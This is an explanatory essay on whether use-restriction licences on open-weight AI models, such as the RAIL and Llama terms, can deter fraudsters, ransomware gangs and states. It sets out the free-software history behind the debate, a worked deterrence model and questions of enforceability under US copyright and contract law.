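# Whether licence restrictions on AI models can constrain actors who ignore the law

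## Model weights, licences and use restrictions

Many AI developers publish their models for anyone to download, under licences that forbid uses such as weapons work, fraud and surveillance. Critics object that criminals and hostile states will ignore these terms, and that regulation should instead address the release of the models and their dangerous capabilities. Defenders answer that a licence is a legal tool developers can use without waiting for a legislature. Judging between these views requires knowing what a person holds after downloading a model and what kind of rule a licence is.

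### What a download hands over

A modern AI model consists mainly of *model weights*, the numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model responds well. Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), an overview by the software analyst firm RedMonk. The technology blog Interconnected gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes.

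Anyone who has a model's weights can run or *fine-tune* it without the developer's involvement. Running it requires a computer with enough memory and ordinary software that uses the weights to compute answers. Kimi K3 is too big for almost any private machine, but many smaller models run on local hardware. Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the user chooses, so that it responds differently.

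An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through the developer's or a partner's service. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, OpenAI and Google publish open-weight model families but reserve their most capable systems for services they control.

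A company that runs a closed model receives every question users ask it, and can record the question, refuse to answer or close the account. An open-weight model can run entirely on the user's own machines. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, counts this as a principal advantage for anyone with confidential data. It also gives fraudsters the same privacy. However, many users pay hosting companies to run open-weight models for them, and those companies can monitor their own servers even when the developer can't see how the model is being used.

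The developer also cannot take back weights that others have downloaded. Removing the file from a website stops new downloads from that site, but people who already have copies can keep them and make more. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* requires users whose rights Meta terminates to delete the model and stop using it, but Meta has to rely on them to delete it. BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, reserved in its licence a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it has no way to exercise that right over a copy on someone else's disconnected computer.

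### Four kinds of rule

The same act, say producing fake news reports to ruin a rival, can fall foul of four different instruments.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright licence | The owner of the copyright | Anyone who copies or adapts the work and so needs the owner's permission | The owner, by suing for infringement |
| Contract | The parties; in practice the developer drafts it | Only those who agreed to it | A party, by suing for breach |
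| Usage policy on a hosted service | The company that runs the service | Its customers | That company, by refusing requests or closing accounts |
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its reach, whether they agreed or not | Police, prosecutors, regulators and courts |

A copyright licence works by permission. The law reserves to the author of a work the right to copy and adapt it, the licence lets other people do so on conditions, and someone who steps outside the conditions may be infringing. A contract works by agreement, so a stranger who never agreed owes nothing under it. Most model licences try to be both. Meta's Llama 2 agreement takes effect when a user clicks "I Accept", or simply when someone uses or distributes any part of the model, and it sends all disputes to the courts of California. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible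 AI*, accordingly give the licensor two possible claims, breach of contract and infringement, and warn that the licensor must be prepared to bring them. (Whether copyright covers weights at all is unsettled.)

A usage policy may read much like a licence. OpenAI's 2024 policy, for instance, prohibited generating material for election campaigns. The difference is that OpenAI runs the machines and can cut a customer off without going to court. The names can mislead, because Meta's licence for Llama 2 incorporates an "Acceptable Use Policy" that reads like the rules of a hosted service but governs a file Meta no longer controls. *Use restriction* here means a licence term, like those in Meta's policy, that forbids certain purposes whoever the user is.

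Statutes apply to people whether or not they consent. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of biometric identification in public spaces, and a San Francisco ordinance bars facial recognition. Such laws can carry fines or prison sentences. A private licence cannot impose a prison sentence, and no public authority is responsible for enforcing it.

### From GPT-2 to Llama 2

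For years researchers gave model weights away with little thought of misuse. But in 2019 OpenAI withheld the weights of its text generator GPT-2, citing fears that people would use it to produce deceptive and abusive text at scale, and then released them nine months later. The obvious choices for developers then were to publish weights without conditions or to withhold them.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the first proposals for use restrictions in AI licences to 2018. The Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) Initiative, which drafts and promotes such licences, followed in 2019. Its early licences covered source code and finished software.

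Contractor and colleagues made the full case for use restrictions in a paper that first circulated in 2020. They argued that companies' ethical guidelines bound nobody and legislation lagged behind the technology, whereas a licence was enforceable and every developer could write one. They thought control mattered most for models that are expensive to recreate, such as GPT-3, which had reportedly cost over $10 million to train. They acknowledged that a licence would not work by itself, and that a licensor has to ask how to detect violations, what consequences should follow and what means of enforcement exist. Violations are already hard to detect when the weights are on a private machine.

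The first big test of the idea was BLOOM, which BigScience released in 2022 under a licence dated 19 May, with an attachment listing thirteen forbidden uses. Stable Diffusion, the popular image generator, came out a few months later under a licence adapted from BLOOM's, and in August BigScience (2022) published a general version for any model. Users had kept asking whether BLOOM was really open, partly because other developers had released models under similar terms for research only. RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* therefore introduced the name OpenRAIL for licences that let anyone use, change and share a model free of charge, provided the use restrictions stay in place.

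In 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under its own licence, which centres on a list of forbidden purposes but also protects Meta's business. A company with more than 700 million monthly users has to ask Meta for a separate licence, and nobody may use Llama 2 or its output to improve a competing language model.

### How the restrictions travel, and what they forbid

A RAIL is a licence that forbids certain uses of a model and requires anyone who passes the model on to forbid them too. Suppose a firm downloads BLOOM, fine-tunes it for customer service and sells the result. The firm may set its own price and most of its own terms, but it must write BigScience's use restrictions into its contract with customers as an enforceable provision, give them a copy of the original licence, and require them to comply. A customer who modifies the model and shares it has the same duties.

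BigScience defined derived models broadly, to include both fine-tuned versions of BLOOM and new models trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly, a technique known as distillation. Offering the model over the internet also counts as distribution, so a hosting company cannot avoid the licence's terms by keeping the file to itself.

Later users see a model's use restrictions only if everyone who passes it on includes the terms, and some people do not. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that some developers trained models using Llama and then released them under an ordinary Apache licence, which they had no right to do. Anyone who downloads one of these models sees no use restrictions.

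As for the forbidden uses themselves, the differences between licences are larger than the common name suggests.

- **Weapons.** Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* rules out military, warfare and espionage uses, work in nuclear industries, and the development of illegal weapons. BLOOM's licence has no weapons clause. It reaches a weapon-maker only where the work is illegal or falls under some other item on the list.
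- **Crime.** BLOOM's first item forbids any use that breaks an applicable law or regulation, local or international. Meta forbids the planning or furthering of crime and spells out examples such as terrorism, human trafficking and the writing of malicious code.
- **Deception.** BigScience forbids spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others, and also impersonation; its general licence of August 2022 names deepfakes. Meta's list covers fraud, disinformation, spam and fake reviews, along with passing off the model's output as the work of a human.

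McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types. Almost all the licences dealt with discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some mentioned military use. Nearly every clause prohibited a use without setting out any procedure.

The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* (2022) leaves enforcement to whoever adopts the licence. It describes the restrictions as a deterrent even when nobody is actively enforcing them, because a licensor always could. It also concedes part of the critics' point, that the mere presence of the restrictions "might not be enough" against some misuse.

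### Who uses them now

Adoption of RAILs was fast at first. McDuff and colleagues counted licences on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models, where each model has its own repository. RAILs covered 209 repositories in September 2022, 4,035 in January 2023 and about 41,700 in January 2024. By then they accounted for 24 per cent of all repositories that carried a licence, second only to Apache 2.0, though they ranked fourth by downloads. A further 3,566 repositories used the Llama 2 licence. Much of the growth in RAILs came from a few prominent models and their derivatives, which had to keep the restrictions, so the repository count overstates how often developers chose them freely.

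The main alternatives are permissive software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0. They let anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose, and require little more than keeping the copyright notice. When RedMonk scanned roughly 2.9 million models on Hugging Face in May 2026, MIT had overtaken the OpenRAIL family as the second most common licence, behind Apache. Almost 70 per cent of the models had no licence. Of those that did, more than two thirds had one approved by the Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open source does not allow use restrictions.

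A count of repositories gives a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as a leading model, so the terms of the best-known families matter more. Among Western developers, these terms have become looser. OpenAI's 2025 gpt-oss models are under Apache 2.0, GeekWire reported. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Google and Meta have since switched to Apache 2.0 too, though Meta's switch applies to Muse Glimmer, a small model announced in August 2026 whose weights had not been released as of early September. In *Latest open artifacts (#22)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) record that NVIDIA replaced its custom licence with OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for models, and that Cohere moved its flagship from non-commercial terms to Apache 2.0. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers an older model, still forbids military use and adds a ban on removing the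 model's safety measures.

One reason for the retreat is that business users dislike custom terms. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, complains in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that the use restrictions in such licences may be well meant but are hard to interpret.

Many Chinese developers chose permissive licences in 2025, but several of the strongest Chinese models released in 2026 had tighter terms. DeepSeek's early licences contained use restrictions, which the company dropped when it released R1 under the MIT licence in early 2025. Many Chinese rivals chose MIT or Apache that year. The tighter terms of 2026 mostly concern money. Kimi K3's licence requires a business that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million in a year, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use (quoted in Willison 2026). Zhipu's GLM-5.3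 has a similar clause that starts at $10 billion and requires a security review by the developer. Alibaba released its largest Qwen 3.8 model under a commercially restrictive licence and a much smaller one under Apache. MiniMax M3 is the exception, because its licence lists prohibited uses as well as a revenue threshold.

Among the leading model families, restrictions on what a model may be used for are therefore becoming less common, while restrictions on who may sell access to it are becoming more common. Many models under the older terms are still in circulation, but it is easy to find a capable model whose licence forbids no uses. DeepSeek V4-Flash, for example, is under the MIT licence, and Forkast puts its downloads from Hugging Face at 4.65 million. Someone who uses it to write scam letters commits fraud but does not breach the licence.

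## The argument that licences cannot bind those who ignore the law

If DeepSeek put a clause against fraud into its licence, the author of the scam letters would have one more rule to break, on top of a criminal law with far heavier penalties. Critics of use restrictions generalise from cases like this. Their argument has five steps:

1. A use restriction works only by threatening the licensee with legal consequences.
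2. Actors already outside the law face no added consequence from it.
3. So a use restriction does not change what those actors do.
4. The gravest harms come from such actors.
5. So regulation should address model weights and dangerous capabilities instead.

Two sections test premise 1 by looking at effects that don't depend on suing the user: "Enforcing terms through hosts, domain registries and other intermediaries" and "Who does obey the terms, and at what cost". "Whether a developer could win in court" tests premise 2, since a clause no court would uphold adds no consequence for anybody. The evidence on premises 3 and 4 is in "What hostile users have done with restricted models". Three sections cover premise 5: "Laws on releasing and possessing model weights", "Limiting what models can do and who can use them" and "Foreign, stolen and already released models".

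Step 3 follows from the first two, but steps 3 and 4 don't give step 5 enough support. The failure of licences against a ransomware gang is no evidence that rules on model weights would work better against the same gang. A developer can also attach a licence to a model while a legislature regulates its release. To justify "instead", a critic has to add that licences do some harm of their own. Henderson and Lemley (2024), for example, warn in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that terms on open-weight models may discourage honest researchers from testing them "while not impeding bad actors", and may leave people falsely believing that someone could take violators to court.

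### Roots in the free software movement

The first three steps come from an older dispute about ordinary software. Richard Stallman founded the Free Software Foundation in 1985 to campaign for programs that their users control. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* (2012), he considered two uses that a developer might want to forbid, fraud and torture. Fraud is already a crime in the United States, so a licence term against it would be superfluous there. States, however, often condone torture by their own security forces. A developer can enforce a licence only through the state, and a state that wants to torture people will ignore the licence. Stallman points out that American courts dismissed lawsuits by victims of US torture on the ground that their treatment was a national security secret. He expects a developer's suit over misused software to end the same way.

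These two examples cover acts that a state punishes and acts that it commits or condones. Plenty of other harmful conduct is private and legal, and a licence could forbid it where no statute does. Stallman discusses such cases too, including a proposal by the animal rights group PETA for a licence against using software to cause pain to vertebrates, but he objects to them for different reasons. He doubts that copyright law can support such terms, and he predicts that users would move to proprietary programs rather than check hundreds of components for prohibitions. Above all, he thinks developers have no right to this power over users, just as a pen maker has no right to decide what people write. A reader who cares less about user freedom could accept his argument about torture and still want a licence that forbids, for example, legal but intrusive surveillance.

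The dispute revived in 2019, when the developer Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License. It let people use a program freely except for activities that "actively and knowingly endanger, harm, or otherwise threaten" the well-being of underprivileged people. Bruce Perens, who had written the rules that became the Open Source Definition, replied in *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The "Hippocratic License" Can't Work* (Perens 2019). He argued that criminal and civil law already exist to stop people from harming others, and that Ehmke was trying to supplement both with a single sentence in a copyright licence. He thought a court was unlikely to enforce that sentence in a way that changed a violator's behaviour. He added that many of the worst offenders are sovereign states or otherwise beyond the reach of copyright law. He offered to support Ehmke if she lobbied for better laws.

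Perens traced his scepticism to the licence of Berkeley SPICE, a circuit simulator. The licence barred the South African police from using the software, though they had never had any use for it. By the time Perens came across the licence, apartheid was long over and the force had Black officers, but the ban still stood.

Much of Perens's essay concerns the wording of the Hippocratic License, and those objections are easier to answer. He notes that people disagree about what counts as harm, and that the classical Hippocratic Oath itself forbids helping with an abortion. He also argues that war leaves the losers underprivileged, so Ehmke's terms would have ruled out the fight against the Nazis, in which his father served. By the end of October 2019 the licence had dropped the word "underprivileged" and defined harm by the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as reproduced in *First Do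 No Harm* (2019). That change answers the objection about the losers in war, but no redrafting could bring a sovereign state under copyright law.

A thought experiment by Matthew Garrett (2020), on the blog mjg59, helps to separate the objection that licence restrictions reduce freedom from the objection that they have no effect. Garrett imagined, without recommending it, a licence that forbids any use that impairs someone else's ability to use the software, such as killing a person with a drone. Like some accepted free software licences, it would limit users to protect users' freedom. The objection about effect would remain, because a drone operator who ignored the Hippocratic License would ignore this licence too.

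The clearest statement of premise 2 came after Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022, when people began asking whether free software licences should withdraw Vladimir Putin's permission to use the software. Kühn (2022), in *Copyleft Won't Solve All Problems, Just Some of Them*, answered for Software Freedom Conservancy, which enforces *copyleft* licences. These let people change and share a program as long as they give recipients the same rights. Kühn wrote that any court or treaty body able to enforce a licence against Putin could also pursue him for war crimes and sanctions violations, which carry much stronger penalties. Corrupt courts are a further obstacle, and the Conservancy pursues none of the many reports of licence violations in Russia it has received over twenty years because it doesn't expect a fair hearing.

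Kühn compares licence restrictions to rules for driving. Car makers don't make safe driving a condition of sale, because traffic law deals with dangerous drivers and its penalties are heavier than any a manufacturer could impose. But the comparison depends on there being a traffic law. Kühn defends copyleft by arguing that no legislature is going to outlaw proprietary software, so licences are the best tool available. A developer worried about a use of AI that no statute forbids could make the same argument for licence restrictions.

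The Free Software Foundation's board repeated the general point in January 2025, in a statement that Slashdot's *Why the FSF is Structured the Way It Is* reprints. It said that use restrictions would not end the practices they target, and that necessary prohibitions must be laws that legislatures adopt democratically. (In April 2026 the Foundation condemned RAILs by name.)

By then others had applied the argument to AI. In *Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI*, a reply to Contractor and colleagues' case for use restrictions, Dodds (2022) wrote that "Bad actors can and will ignore licences". Dodds added that most of the harm may already have happened by the time a developer discovers a breach, and that withdrawing permission doesn't repair it. The post recommends regulating powerful models the way governments regulate medicines and pesticides. Henderson, Mitchell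 and colleagues (2022) similarly argued in *Self-Destructing Models* that relying on licences alone means assuming that malicious actors will respect them and that somebody can sue those who don't. They noted that the offenders may be hard to identify and may live in countries that don't enforce licences.

### The deterrence calculation

Whether a legal threat changes what someone does depends on what else that person stands to gain and lose. In a simple model of deterrence, an actor goes ahead with an act if

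*B* > *C* + *p* × *S*

where *B* is the benefit, *C* is the practical cost in staff, equipment and time, *p* is the probability of a sanction and *S* is the size of that sanction. Someone who faces several possible sanctions works out *p* × *S* for each and adds them up. A use restriction adds one more such product to the sum. It stops the act only if this product is at least as large as the gain that remains after practical costs and all the other sanctions.

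Suppose four actors want to use the same open-weight model in ways its licence forbids. A listed company wants to sell medical advice. This is legal where the company operates, but Henderson and colleagues note that OpenRAIL licences prohibit it. A small fraud business wants to write scam letters. A ransomware gang, which locks victims' computers and demands payment to release them, wants help with its software. An intelligence service wants to sort stolen documents. The numbers below are invented and are in thousands of dollars.

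| Actor | Benefit | Practical cost | Expected sanction from existing law | Gain without the licence term | Expected sanction from the licence | Gain with the licence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 800 | 30% × 5,000 = 1,500 | −700 |
| Small fraud business | 300 | 50 | 10% × 2,000 = 200 | 50 | 1% × 500 = 5 | 45 |
| Ransomware gang | 5,000 | 500 | 2% × 20,000 = 400 | 4,100 | 0.1% × 500 = 0.5 | 4,099.5 |
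| Intelligence service | 20,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 18,000 | 0 | 18,000 |

The licence stops only the listed company, which the developer can easily find and which has a lot to lose. Real companies probably reason in much the same way. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) expects private businesses to comply with the terms on open-weight models because of the legal risk, even though it is unclear whether many of those terms are enforceable.

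The fraud business carries on, but it would become unprofitable if the developer could raise the chance of a successful claim from 1 per cent to a little over 10 per cent, because the expected loss would then exceed 50. So premise 2 is not strictly true of this business, which does face an added consequence, but one too small to deter it. The gang would still gain 3,600 even if a judgment of 500 were certain. The intelligence service has its own government's permission, and no court will make it pay anything.

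Putting a money value on prison or on a state's secrets is artificial, and people don't always calculate. Deterrence also depends on the *p* the actor believes in. The RAIL Initiative's claim that restrictions deter even without enforcement could hold for a nervous fraudster who overestimates the danger, but it is less plausible for a gang that already lives with the risk of arrest.

### Deterring, denying and disrupting

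There are three ways to constrain someone who means harm. *Deterring* them means making the consequences of an act bad enough that they choose not to do it, *denying* them means making the act impossible, and *disrupting* them means stopping the act once it has begun. A use restriction is an attempt to deter, and in the formula it changes only the sanction. It leaves the model just as capable and just as easy to run.

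Denying access raises the practical cost. Suppose the developer withholds the weights and screens its users, so that each of the four has to steal the model, rent it under a false name or hire more staff to do the work by hand. If this adds 1,000 to everyone's practical cost, the fraud business gives up, since it had only 50 to gain. The gang still comes out 3,100 ahead and the intelligence service 17,000, so stopping them would take an added cost of 4,100 and 18,000 respectively. The listed company also drops its plan, whatever the licence allows. Many people with harmless plans would do the same, a loss that a licence avoids.

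A developer can also make misuse harder while still publishing the weights. Henderson and colleagues proposed training models to resist adaptation to harmful tasks, so that an adversary would need more computing power, data and talent. They aimed to make adaptation so demanding that starting from scratch would be the better option.

All this assumes that nobody else offers a comparable model. If a similar one is available under the MIT licence and costs only 20 more to use, the fraud business switches to it and still gains 30. The listed company can also switch and launch its medical service, gaining 780 without breaching anything, so the licence no longer stops the one actor it had stopped. Henderson and colleagues warned developers who restrict access of this problem, because a single open model of equal capability gives malicious actors an alternative.

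Disruption reduces the wrongdoer's benefit. The gang's practical costs and expected criminal penalties come to 900, against a benefit of 5,000. To make its business unprofitable, the police would have to break up 82 per cent of its operations before they paid off. Breaking up half would still be worthwhile, because it would spare half the victims even if the gang stayed in business. A deterrent that fails to deter spares no victims. Developers can sometimes use a licence to disrupt wrongdoing by asking a web host to take something down, which doesn't require the wrongdoer to care about the licence.

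### The bad man and the outlaw

In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested a way to study law without confusing it with morality. He said that anyone who wants to know only the law should look at it as a "bad man" does, who cares only about the material consequences and wants to predict what the courts will do to him. A good man keeps a contract because he promised to, but to the bad man a contract means that he will have to pay damages if he breaks it, and he may decide that breaking it is worth the price.

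Holmes's bad man has no scruples, but he pays close attention to courts because they can take his money, so he will comply with a licence if breaching it could lose him enough. A listed company behaves the same way. The argument against licences depends on a different kind of person, one who can see that the courts will do nothing to him, or nothing he would notice beside what he already risks.

People who make the argument often treat doing harm and ignoring the law as the same thing. In a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, atai (2022) wrote that an evil-doer "by definition does not obey rules and laws". That definition makes premise 2 automatically true of evil-doers, but the premise then doesn't cover a surveillance contractor who does real harm and obeys every court order. Whether a court can reach an actor matters more here than how wicked the actor is.

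The word "only" makes premise 1 too strong, because the good man follows the terms without fearing a lawsuit. In *Ethical Licenses Talking Points*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell concedes that some users will ignore the terms but relies on developers and institutions to police themselves, with enforcement as a possibility. The argument still holds for the cases that worry the critics, such as ransomware gangs, since nobody expects them to comply out of conscience.

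Actors also differ in how much practical difficulty they can overcome. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe the adversaries they have in mind before they test a model. The taxonomy has six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Zhang designed it for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A *sophisticated threat actor* is an organised group with the skill, money and time to pursue a harmful aim despite resistance, a definition that covers the gang and the intelligence service but not the fraud business.

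None of the six attributes covers whether a court can reach the actor, which matters most for a licence. A lone amateur in a country without working courts is as safe from a developer's lawyers as an intelligence service is, though a modest increase in practical difficulty might well stop the amateur. A large company can overcome much more practical difficulty but is still easy to sue. Most critics have sophisticated threat actors in mind when they say that licences are useless, but their argument applies equally to the amateur.

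### Murderers ignore the law too

A defender of licences can reply that the same argument would make laws against murder pointless, because murderers ignore them. A rule that some people break may still deter others. *Thoughts on the Hippocratic License*, a blog post by a developer who uses that licence, compares it with laws against discrimination in hiring. Officials don't sit in on job interviews, but employers who might discriminate still have to think twice.

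The critics can answer that murder laws and licences are enforced differently. After a murder the state pays detectives to find the killer, and it can ask another country to extradite him. If convicted, he goes to prison, where he is much less able to kill again, so criminal law can restrain even people it failed to deter. A developer can only sue, and to succeed it must discover the breach, identify the user, find a court with power over that person, win the case and collect the money. If each of these five steps had a fifty-fifty chance, *p* would be about 3 per cent. A user who lost the case would owe money but would probably still have the weights.

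Hiring law falls between the two. Its enforcers are rarely present when an employer breaks it, but employers have addresses, assets and staff who can testify. Hiring law is therefore a good comparison for companies that download models, but a poor one for anonymous users.

The critics' answer is convincing for the fraud business and the gang, but less so for the intelligence service, because police and prisons seldom reach a foreign spy agency either. If failure against foreign states were reason enough to reject a rule, it would also be a reason to reject most criminal statutes on espionage. The critics have a stronger case if they claim only that a licence adds very little to what criminal law already does to criminals, and that neither does much about a hostile state.

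### From licences to weights

Premise 4 is about who does the damage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users of open-weight models lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the risk from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes considerable expertise and other resources. AI companies also worry about states. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

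The premise is weaker for smaller models. Running a model that fits on a laptop doesn't take a well-resourced organisation, and thousands of small frauds may do more damage in total than one spectacular attack. Some serious harms also come from actors who obey their own country's laws, such as a government that spies on its citizens under a statute it wrote. The phrase "outside the law" covers such actors only if it includes those above the law, like Stallman's torturing state.

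The free software critics would mostly accept the argument up to step 3 but disagree with it after that. Stallman, Perens and the Free Software Foundation's board want legislatures to prohibit harmful acts, and none of them proposes to restrict the software. Kühn argues explicitly against restricting software, on the ground that programs are more like books than bombs and that governments should punish actions and leave knowledge alone. Stallman does allow developers one kind of control, the choice of which functions to build into a program. Applied to AI, that would let a developer leave out a dangerous capability but not forbid its use.

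Those who would regulate weights reply that prohibiting misuse comes too late when nobody can catch the person responsible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of open-weight models, takes the strictest position, that a model a developer cannot release safely "must not be released at all". One advantage of such a rule, if it were law, is that it would apply to the developer, which usually has an address, assets and lawyers. Even a developer that, like Holmes's bad man, cared only about avoiding penalties would comply if the penalty were large enough. The rule would not depend on the ransomware gang's obedience, because the gang would have to find another model. If it could download an equally good one for free, the rule would hinder it very little.

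## Whether a developer could win in court

The listed company in the deterrence example dropped its plan because it faced a 30 per cent chance of losing $5 million. If the chance had been below 16 per cent, it would have gone ahead, and the licence would have stopped none of the four actors. So how courts would treat the terms matters even for businesses that obey the law.

Suppose A and B are both in the United States. A downloads an open-weight model from the developer's page and clicks to accept a licence that forbids fraud and requires anyone who shares the model to impose the same ban on recipients. A then re-uploads the model without the licence terms, and B downloads that copy and uses it to write scam letters. The developer knows who they both are and wants to sue.

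In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Indiana Law Journal, June 2025), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, examine the claims a developer could bring under American law. They expect the developer to have a hard time.

### Is there anything to license?

A copyright claim would serve the developer best, because copyright binds even people who never agreed to the licence. If copyright covered the weights, B would have needed permission to copy them, and A could not have given B the model free of the licence terms.

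Open-source licences depend on the copyright owner's power to withdraw permission from people who break the terms. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the terms of an open-source licence were conditions that the owner could enforce through copyright. If there is no copyright in the work, withdrawing permission has no effect, because nobody needed it.

Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't cover weights, partly because no person writes them. The US Copyright Office protects a work only if a person had creative control over it and "actually formed" its expressive elements. It compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client who instructs an artist, and does not treat the client as the author. A developer chooses the training data and method but not the individual weights, so it controls the result no more directly than someone who writes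 a prompt. Developers can edit some behaviours by hand, but the training process determines most of the model.

Weights are also functional. American copyright law does not protect any procedure, process or method of operation, and a model's weights are in effect a procedure for turning a question into an answer.

Compiled software complicates the argument that copyright doesn't protect model weights. It consists of ones and zeros that hardly anyone can read, and its purpose is to make a machine do something, yet copying it is infringement. A person who downloads a model also copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces those ones and zeros from a program that somebody wrote, whereas weights are not translated from a human-written program. That seems right for most models, though a court could still decide that choosing the data and steering the training took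 enough creativity for copyright to apply.

A developer could look for copyright elsewhere in the system:

- **The training data.** Developers take most of it from other people. A claim to the selection would need some creativity in the selecting, and scraping whatever is available on the internet shows very little.
- **The software that runs the model.** Copyright probably does cover this, but users can switch to other software that reads the same weights.
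- **Texts the developer wrote and the model memorised.** Copying the model would then mean copying the texts. A Munich court accepted the underlying idea in July 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it held that musical works memorised in models on German servers were infringing copies. However, a developer who argued this would be helping the authors and musicians who sue AI companies.

Scholars whom Henderson and Lemley cite have raised similar doubts about copyright in weights under Canadian and EU law. The EU, unlike the United States, also gives database makers a right of their own, but a developer would first have to show that weights are a database. In August 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reported no settled precedent on the question and judged weights less likely than source code to qualify for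 protection. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) found no agreement on whether ordinary open-source licences can govern weights.

Even a clear copyright might not be enough to enforce a ban on fraud. American courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from covenants, which are just promises. An owner can sue for infringement only if a condition is broken. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court also required a link between the broken term and the owner's rights under copyright, such as copying and distribution. A's duty to pass the terms on has that link, because it governs how A may distribute the model. A ban on deceiving pensioners is harder to connect to copying, so a court might treat it as a covenant, which the developer could enforce only under contract law.

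None of this doubt arises with ordinary programs such as the hacking tool Cobalt Strike, whose owner obtained court orders over pirated copies.

### Who agreed to the terms?

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) found online terms attached to all 86 of the tools it examined. American courts generally enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, but usually not terms that were only posted on a website. If a notice beside a sign-in button says that continuing means accepting, the outcome depends on the details. The official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion now require a click. A is therefore bound by contract, unless something else invalidates the terms.

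B is not bound by the contract. As Henderson and Lemley put it, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." Meta's licence for Llama 2 treats mere use of the model as acceptance, but B could hardly accept terms that A had deleted. Courts have sometimes let restrictions on software bind its later holders, but they are reluctant to do so. The restriction also has to attach to some kind of property, so the doubt about copyright applies here too.

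A great many people are probably in B's position. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from models to the applications that people built with them. Licences written specifically for AI, which may prohibit uses such as surveillance, carried over from model to application in only 4.2 per cent of cases. The paper advises rights holders who need compliance to add contracts or controlled access, because "a restrictive license is not enforcement". *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) points out that customers of hosted models often can't see the original terms either.

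Suppose instead that A had kept the terms and B had accepted them. B would then have a contract with A, but it isn't clear that the original developer could enforce it. Mitchell's *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* examines this problem in the general licence that BigScience published in 2022. The licence requires A to make the use restrictions enforceable but doesn't specify whether A, BigScience or the person B harmed may enforce them. It also doesn't specify whether A has to sue, or whether BigScience could sue A for doing nothing.

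Mitchell compared the question to Software Freedom Conservancy's suit against the television maker Vizio. The Conservancy had bought Vizio televisions and argued that, as a buyer, it could enforce a software licence it wasn't a party to. If a court accepted a similar argument for a RAIL, a victim of harassment might be able to sue the harasser for breaking the licence.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

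A has one more defence, called *preemption*, which could defeat even a contract that A plainly accepted. Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal copyright law displaces state law that intrudes on the area it governs. A developer who has no copyright in the weights may therefore be unable to create a similar right by contract.

The Copyright Act expressly preempts state-law rights equivalent to a copyright owner's exclusive rights. Most courts test for equivalence by asking whether the plaintiff must prove an extra element that makes the claim different in kind from infringement. The federal appeals courts disagree about whether a contract supplies that element.

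*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the leading case for enforcing contracts. ProCD sold a database under a licence that forbade commercial use. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence, reasoning that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to a copyright. On this view, the agreement itself is the extra element that distinguishes a contract claim from a copyright claim, so copyright law almost never overrides a contract. Many courts have followed the decision.

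The Second Circuit took a different view in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, and it accused Google of copying the transcriptions and showing them in search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it couldn't sue for copyright infringement and instead sued for breach of its terms of service. The court rejected the claim because Genius was trying to use its terms to control reproduction and derivative use, which copyright law governs. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Sixth Circuit, and perhaps the Ninth, are also unwilling to follow *ProCD*.

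Copyright may not protect weights at all, but that doesn't help the developer, because the Sixth Circuit has said that preemption reaches further than copyright protection does. Congress left facts and ideas unprotected so that everyone could use them, and a company could defeat that purpose if it could restrict their use through standard terms.

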